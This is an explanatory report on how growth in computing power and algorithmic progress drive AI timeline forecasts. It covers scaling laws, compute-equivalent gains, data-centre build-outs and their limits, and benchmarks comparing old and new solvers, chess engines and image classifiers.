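# Algorithmic progress and hardware growth as drivers of AI timelines, and why algorithmic breakthroughs are hard to date

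## How computing power and algorithms combine in AI progress

Artificial intelligence systems improve because developers use more computing power to build them, find better methods of using that power, and collect more and better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same drivers, which it calls compute, algorithmic advances and data. Forecasters combine them to estimate when the world will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Such an estimate, called an AI timeline, is a probability distribution over dates. Computing power is easier to forecast than algorithmic progress because chips can be counted and companies order them well ahead, while nobody can schedule the discovery of a new algorithm.

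### Training and the scaling law

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. For a language model, the computer takes a passage of text and calculates the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and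 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The usual measure of error is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token, averaged over a body of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute, with some of the trends running over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. Chinchilla's developers, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

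L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, and the D term is the error from training on a finite number of tokens. The original constants were slightly off because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published figures were rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366.

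Those constants give Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, which is 0.16 above the floor. Ten times the compute, divided well between parameters and tokens, removes about a third of that excess and brings the loss to 1.92. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the true token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, against a ceiling of 16.2%. Because the loss averages over all tokens, easy and hard, a small fall can accompany a large gain on difficult tasks.

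The exponents vary between studies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted the shorter form L = E + A·C^−α to much smaller models on different data. In their fit, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the excess loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

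### How a better algorithm moves the curve

Excess loss plotted against compute on logarithmic axes is close to a straight line, and a better algorithm moves that line to the left. If the new method needs k times less compute for the same result, the short formula becomes L = E + A·(kC)^−α. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to read the shift, as less compute for a fixed capability or as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. On the Chinchilla figures, a method with k = 10 would remove a third of the excess loss without additional hardware.

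The factor k has a name, the compute-equivalent gain, from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance at the same C with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved result.
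4. Divide C′ by C.

An innovation that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2. Often the data give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a small language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from the tools was more than 20 on those tests.

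A compute-equivalent gain applies to a particular measure of performance. Extra training compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a method of training models on human examples and preferences, produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks.

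An innovation's gain may also depend on scale. A single number k describes the gain fully only if the old and new lines are parallel. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that better architectures and optimizers shifted the error curve without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper slope for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, than for its predecessor, the LSTM, so they define the gain as a function of compute. An innovation whose gain grows with compute is called scale-dependent.

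### Effective compute and its parts

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early example. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell 25-fold. The product of these factors, 7.5 million, is meant to estimate how many times more compute 2012 methods would have needed to match the systems of 2018. Hernandez and Brown call this estimate speculative because it applies an efficiency trend from image recognition to systems that played Go or translated text.

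Researchers usually infer the efficiency factor from the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the output growth that labour and capital do not account for. The residual includes every other source of improvement, such as better training data, so a study that cannot separate data from methods is measuring software progress, of which algorithmic progress is only a part. The same work warns that simply multiplying compute by efficiency gives the wrong result if algorithms help mainly at large scale. In its extreme example, algorithmic improvements raise capability only while compute keeps ahead of them, so progress eventually stops if compute is frozen.

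An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues that it would be a mistake to count distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a larger one, as effective compute at the frontier. Distillation makes an existing capability much cheaper to reproduce, but it does not let a developer surpass the larger model on the same budget.

Physical training compute is itself a product:

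training compute = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For large models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. These medians multiply to 3.6, a little below the measured growth in training compute of 4.2 times a year, because some models lack data on one or more factors. Chip counts measure spending only roughly, because the price per chip also changes. Over the longer period since 2010, Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute to increased spending. Run length has the nearest limit, as Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

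### Dividing the credit

If training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold. A simple way to divide this growth between the two is to count doublings. Quadrupling is 2 doublings and tripling is about 1.58, for a total of 3.58, so compute accounts for 56% of the growth and algorithms for 44%. In general, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the product. The shares don't depend on the period. After two years, compute has grown 16-fold and efficiency 9-fold, and the shares are still 56% and 44%.

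By the same calculation, about 40% of the growth in training compute in Epoch AI's yearly figures came from more chips, a third from longer runs and a little over a quarter from faster chips. If those proportions held in the example, faster chips would account for only about 15% of the growth in effective compute. Most of the growth in compute has come from buying more chips and running them for longer, so "compute" and "hardware" are not interchangeable in this debate.

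Logarithmic shares can divide the growth of an input, but not an improvement in results, such as points on a test. Results do not rise in proportion to effective compute, and the causes interact. For example, if more compute alone adds 10 points to a score, better algorithms alone add 5, and both together add 30, the credit for each depends on which is added first. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) faced this problem with image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and used the Shapley decomposition, which averages each cause's contribution over every possible order.

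| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 | 20 |
| Algorithms first | 25 | 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The averages add up to the full 30 points. Of these, 15 appear only when both causes are present, and the Shapley rule splits those 15 equally. The rule is a fair convention, and with three causes it works the same way over six orders. It cannot show which cause produced the joint gain, since neither would have produced it alone. It also requires a figure for each cause on its own, which the historical record rarely includes. For example, nobody trained the networks of 2012 on the computers of 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu take the missing figures from a fitted statistical model, so any errors in that model affect the shares.

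### Cheaper routes and new building blocks

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. One is reaching an existing capability with less compute, such as training an AlexNet-level classifier with a fraction of the original amount. The other is finding an algorithmic building block, a method that makes possible a capability that earlier methods could not reach with any affordable amount of compute.

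Suppose the scaling law for an old method levels off at 30% error on some task, however much compute the method receives, and the law for a new method levels off at 5%. Both methods can reach 35% error with finite compute, so the compute-equivalent gain, which is the ratio of the two amounts, is also finite. The old method can never reach 20% error. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is then undefined, or informally that the old algorithm would need "infinite" compute. This also makes the pace of progress hard to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the choice of an easy or a hard accuracy target can change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten, because early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach the hard one.

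Most cases are less absolute, and whether a method counts as a building block depends on how much compute is available. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, a 2013 game-playing method, could have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to match DeepMind's program AlphaGo at Go. If compute grows fourfold each year, a thousandfold gap closes in five years and a trillionfold gap in twenty without any new ideas, unless the method reaches a plateau where more compute no longer improves it.

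Once a capability exists, researchers can measure how much compute it takes to reproduce each year and extrapolate the trend. They can't do this for a breakthrough before it arrives, because no earlier system had the capability it makes possible. Efficiency studies tend to miss a breakthrough's contribution afterwards too. The series that starts with AlexNet, for example, leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities were probably the larger part of algorithmic progress, perhaps worth a factor of 100 or more. On their measured figures, compute supplied 80% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018. Adding a further factor of 100 for unmeasured breakthroughs lowers that share to 62%.

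*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a related distinction in a model of AI systems that do AI research. Efficiency is research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Neither can replace the other, just as no number of first-year computer-science students can do the work of one leading researcher. Tadepalli's model differs from the picture above because its compute is used to run finished models, and its capability rises smoothly with the level of technology, which rules out a sudden building block.

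### From effective compute to a date

The simplest timeline estimates guess how many times more effective compute AGI would need than today's frontier models (the most capable of their time) have used, then divide the logarithm of that gap by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the gap is a millionfold and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the estimate is 5.6 years. If efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling, the estimate rises to 6.6 years, and with no efficiency gains it rises to 10. The size of the gap matters at least as much. At 12-fold growth a year, a thousandfold gap takes 2.8 years to close and a billionfold gap takes 8.3. Forecasters put a probability distribution on each quantity and obtain a distribution over dates. A low figure for software progress can push the middle of that distribution back by a decade, as Epoch AI's essay notes of one prominent model.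 These estimates assume that present methods would reach AGI with enough effective compute. If AGI needs a building block that nobody has found, the gap for today's methods may be infinite, in which case the calculation gives no date.

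## How fast AI computing power grows, and how far ahead it can be seen

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4-fold to 6-fold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. For notable models of every kind, including image classifiers and game-playing programs, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much and the most of any training run with a public estimate.

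Growth slowed for a while around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this was because runs above 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Data on training runs since early 2025 is sparse because leading companies disclose little about them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own scenario, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier.

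### Transistors, prices and spending

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, can improve without more transistors. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who switches to the shorter format doubles the available compute. Prices can also change when the technology doesn't. Renting an AI chip for an hour became about 30% more expensive in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

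Since 2023, the performance that buyers get per dollar has improved by 49% a year after inflation. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Blackwell. Over the same boom, the cost of a frontier training run has climbed about 3.5-fold a year. The two factors multiply to 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth and price-performance for one quarter. (The cost of a run includes the time it occupies the chips, so longer runs count as spending here.)

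Growth in spending alone would have raised training compute 3.5-fold a year. With flat budgets, improvements in price-performance would have taken almost six years to raise it tenfold, instead of 17 months. Most of the growth would therefore disappear if budgets stopped rising, while an end to Moore's law would remove only part of the smaller contribution from price-performance.

### Total capacity

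Chip sales give a broader measure than individual training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when demand first surged after ChatGPT and the H100 was new, it grew about 6-fold. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, but the effect is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, since installation takes months.

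A forecast that counts only operations per second will understate growth in the capacity for agentic inference, which means running trained models on long tasks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A model that writes text one token at a time often waits for data to arrive from memory, so a chip with faster memory can serve many more agents without performing many more operations. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new Epoch AI index that captures such differences between chips.

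The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

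### Why supply is visible years ahead

A developer could once rent enough chips for a frontier run within days. At today's scale someone has to construct the building, the power supply and sometimes the chip factory first. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimate how long each step takes:

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
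|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These delays give outsiders time to see new capacity coming. Epoch AI looks for construction sites in company announcements, permits and satellite images. It uses the size of the chillers and cooling towers to infer how much heat a site can remove, and so how much electricity its chips can draw. It converts that power into computing power using the efficiency of the chips the owner usually buys, and estimates opening dates from permits and the state of the buildings. Epoch AI expects that, 80% of the time,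 its estimates for the largest site at any given time will be within a factor of 1.3 on computing power and within three months on the opening date. In June 2026 it concluded that nobody would open a site much bigger than xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, before the second half of 2027. Two sites more than twice that size should open around the start of 2028.

For dates beyond the current construction sites, forecasters work from totals. In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether anyone could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Its calculation for power went roughly as follows:

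1. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15% growth a year they would have 90 GW by 2030.
2. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI.
3. The largest company might hold a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW.
4. The run would need about 6 GW, after allowing for more efficient chips, shorter number formats and longer training.

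The run therefore looked feasible, though the range for step 3 was wide (2 to 45 GW). Similar calculations gave limits of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP from chip supply and at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP from latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a large model and between chips.

### Two projections against the outcome

The 2024 calculation implied that AI data centres in North America would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. In late November 2026 Epoch AI counted 15.7 GW at 99 sites, most of them in the United States. The projection was clearly too low, especially since Epoch AI's database had covered less than half of the world's AI compute two months earlier.

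Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) provides a more specific test. It named five sites likely to pass 1 GW of total facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. The later figures cover only the power for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring total facility power to about 1.2 to 1.4 times that amount, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

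| Site | Projected to pass 1 GW | Computing power supply, late November 2026 | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.5 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March, borderline | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 676 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |

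Two sites had clearly passed the mark by November, Abilene probably had, and two had not. The earliest sites were also behind schedule. New Carlisle seems to have passed the mark around March, and in early April Colossus 2 still had well under half of its November computing power. The projection of scale was more accurate. It put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the November figure was 1.475 million. Errors of several months are small for a forecast that spans years, though they matter to a company waiting for its chips.

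When the AI Futures Project graded its April 2025 scenario, it found that compute had grown mostly as predicted, except possibly for the largest training run. Progress across all its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. The group says most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of compute.

### What could break the trend

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to run short first. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Developers can work around a local shortage by spreading a training run over several sites or by generating their own electricity from gas or solar power, which takes an estimated three to five years from the decision. A power shortage is therefore more likely to delay growth than to stop it. The bottlenecks in chip supply are high-bandwidth memory production and the advanced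 packaging that joins memory to processor. Epoch AI estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents would be available for one training run in 2030, a twentyfold range that reflects how much less certain supply is beyond current orders.

Export controls affect mainly where the chips go, so they matter more for China's own progress than for when anyone first reaches a given amount of compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some restricted hardware also reaches China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade records in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia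 over 15 months, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's Stargate project has a site, has banned future data centres, and Epoch AI also notes resistance to a Stargate site in Michigan. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. A ban in one town can push a project to another. Many of the sites due by 2028 are already under construction, so opposition is more likely to affect sites needed after that.

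Money is the hardest limit to judge, because larger budgets have supplied most of the growth in computing power. The five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are willing. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Most of the loans depend on a supplier's guarantee. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion of the chip debt, for which Broadcom promised to cover most losses, but demanded 8.5% on debt without such a promise. The Information instead considers capital the main bottleneck, and cites projections that data centres would need nearly $7 trillion by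 2030.

The argument that lenders are willing dates from August 2026, before AI shares fell. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), and technology shares dropped again on 4 December. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed November's worst day to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, and they may make lenders and guarantors more cautious. Given the lead times, any cut in orders would probably not affect computing capacity until about 2028.

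### When growth would slow, and by how much

Forecasters have previously predicted the end of this trend too early. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would almost certainly prevent compute from growing as fast as it had in the previous decade. Compute had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or 5.3-fold a year. Compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since.

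The length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

Second and Ho expect lead times to have a larger effect. They estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between a decision to invest and a finished model, so investors wait longer to see whether the last round paid off. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for the longer delays, Epoch AI expects one around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold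 a year. The expected slowdown had not started by November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold.

Those rates cannot continue indefinitely while the world's stock of compute grows more slowly. If the two companies' compute quadruples each year and the world's total triples, their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. To sustain 4-fold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

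*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, reaches a similar date for different reasons. It argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding cannot sustain the pace of compute growth beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's increase would then take until about 2050. On a logarithmic scale, compute would grow about half as fast as it does now. If training budgets stopped rising and training runs got no longer, training compute would grow only through better price-performance, by about 1.5-fold a year at the recent rate of improvement.

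## Old and new programs compared on the same task

If an old program still runs, researchers can measure the contributions of software and hardware directly. They run the old and new programs on both an old and a new computer, using the same problems each time. The four results show how much performance improves from each change alone and from both together. Researchers have run this test, in whole or in part, on logic solvers, optimisation software and chess programs.

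### A two-by-two test

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran all four combinations. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true-or-false values of its variables that make the whole formula true. The experiment used three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019. Each had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas, on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a Xeon machine from 2019. These are the average numbers of formulas solved:

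| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new computer alone added 27 solved formulas, and the new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, so about half of the gain appeared only when both were present. The Shapley decomposition splits that half equally, which gives software 76 formulas (55%) and hardware 62 (45%). Software's lead disappears if a formula counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves it, because either change alone then raises the total from 87 to 124.

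The new computer helped some solvers much more than others. Among old solvers, it raised siege's score from 37 to 93 but Grasp's only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won a solver contest in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new computer and only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it is strongly tuned for modern machines. The table can't show whether anyone would have written the new solvers without the new computers. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a blog post, suggests that better hardware lets researchers try more ideas. If so, part of the improvement counted as software progress in the table is due to hardware.

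### Optimisation software

A linear programming solver finds the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran the best solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer. On problems that both generations could solve, the new software was about 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. Unchanged old code ran about 20 times faster on the modern computer than on a Pentium III, so hardware contributed more than software in linear programming but less in mixed-integer programming.

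The factor of 50 leaves out most of the progress. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard mixed-integer collection, even with a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken, so any average that includes such problems depends on an arbitrary choice about how to count failures. If each failure counts as the full time limit, the speed-up is 37-fold with a limit of one hour and 335-fold with a limit of 24 hours. Adding a heavy penalty for failures raises it above 8,000-fold. However, developers had tuned the newer solvers on some of these problems, so the results overstate their advantage.

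Koch and colleagues write that hard problems almost always first become solvable through a better algorithm. Typically, algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, and after that most further gains come from hardware. No solver could solve one linear problem with 29 million variables when researchers published it in 2008. The first solution, a year later, took 139 days. About a decade after that, modern software on a large computer solved it in 16.5 hours. This 200-fold speed-up doesn't include the earlier progress that made the problem solvable.

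Over longer periods, software's lead over hardware depends heavily on how hardware progress is defined. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold software speed-up for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold hardware speed-up between 1993 and 2015. Hernandez and Brown, who reviewed a similar 21-year record, attribute only about a 1,500-fold speed-up to Moore's law. Depending on which hardware figure is used, software improved either slightly more than hardware or several hundred times more. Hernandez and Brown caution that the head of a solver company designed the benchmark behind their software figure and had an incentive to show large gains.

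### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an essay from 2020, estimates how well a later chess program, Stockfish 8, would have played on older computers, based on games against slower versions of itself. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a desktop PC from 1994. The essay estimates that better software was worth 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrinks on still slower machines, which can't examine enough positions for a clever search to matter.

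A follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, while affordable processors had become only 8 times faster. That is five doublings for software and three for hardware. The eightfold faster processor also raised the old version's Elo rating, which measures players by their results against one another, by 189 points. This would close 30–50% of its gap to the new version, depending on the rating list, so the paper attributes 30–50% of the progress to computing power.

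That share is too high. Both lists measure the gap on equal hardware, so the whole gap is due to software, and the 189 points from the faster processor must be added to it. Hardware's share of the total is then between a quarter and a third. All the games allowed about 30 seconds of thinking time or less, so the result may not hold for slower tournament chess.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) divides the credit differently. It attributes to computing power half or more of the improvement in each of the five areas it examines: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. That share includes gains from the changes to algorithms that developers needed to use the extra power, whereas the Shapley rule would divide these joint gains between computing power and algorithms.

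### Smooth averages and rare jumps

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records on SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Progress was mostly fairly smooth from year to year. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of that gain.

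Progress is much less smooth for individual problems and over shorter periods. Almost all of the progress in chess software between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come in a single jump. Among the SAT records that Grace reproduces, one formula couldn't be solved within a limit of 3,000 seconds in 1994 but took a fifth of a second in 1996. The solvers of 2008 still couldn't solve another. The researcher who compiled these records chose them to illustrate fast progress, and the hardware used is unclear, but faster chips can't explain a speedup that large in two years.

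A better-controlled example comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote solvers for several generations of SAT methods in a uniform style. When Fichte and colleagues ran them on the 2019 computer, the oldest method, a backtracking search, solved 4 of the 200 formulas. Its successor, which learns a new constraint from each dead end, solved 98. Simplifying the formulas first narrowed the gap, with the two methods solving 45 and 104. Commercial optimisation software made a similar jump. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart in which one release was almost ten times faster than the previous one after the developers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions. The chart labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog" because the developers were using existing theory.

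Sudden improvements on individual problems can average out to a smooth trend. Hernandez and Brown found that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and they partly attribute this regularity to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty. Such an average can be extrapolated with some confidence, but it helps little in predicting when a particular problem will be solved. It is the better guide to AGI timelines if AGI requires progress on many separate skills, while the history of individual problems is more relevant if AGI depends on one missing method.

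Grace warns that people tend to measure and report the fields that are improving fast. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduced this bias by drawing its sample from 57 textbooks and tracing each problem through more than 1,137 research papers. It found 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. A new method counted as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the input size n, for example as n log n instead of n². The average family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

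Just under half of the families showed little or no progress. Some already had the best possible algorithm, while others may have received little attention or remained intractable. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because researchers replaced a method whose steps grow exponentially with one whose steps grow as a power of n. In 1971 alone, the best method for building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items, went from exponential to cubic to nearly linear time. No exact method has improved on that since. Between 1940 and 2019, the chance that a family would move from n² steps to n was about 0.5% a year.

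Because these improvements change how fast the work grows, they matter more on larger problems:

| Input size | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware at all three problem sizes, so the solver results describe successful fields rather than algorithms in general. AI is also a successful field with heavy investment, so the solvers are the closer comparison. But the rates don't transfer to AI, because Sherry and Thompson studied methods that guarantee an exact answer, while training a neural network produces an approximate one.

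### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown applied the software half of this design to AI. They compared 16 image classifiers by the compute each needed to match AlexNet, retraining most of them from public code. To match it, a classifier had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They counted operations instead of hours, so the speed of the computer did not affect the comparison. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes and half as many operations per image, so training it took 44 times less compute.

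This means the required compute halved about every 16 months, a result that informed the 2020 timeline forecast known as Biological Anchors. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Software therefore improved faster than chips did, though not faster than training compute grew.

The trend is based on five successive records. GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet in 2014. None of the other classifiers tested beat it until 2017, when MobileNet reached a factor of 11 and ShuffleNet 21. A revised ShuffleNet reached 25 in 2018, followed by EfficientNet at 44. The exact factors depend on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold and the halving time only a month or two longer. The figures also exclude compute used in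 research, such as the automated search over possible designs that EfficientNet's developers ran.

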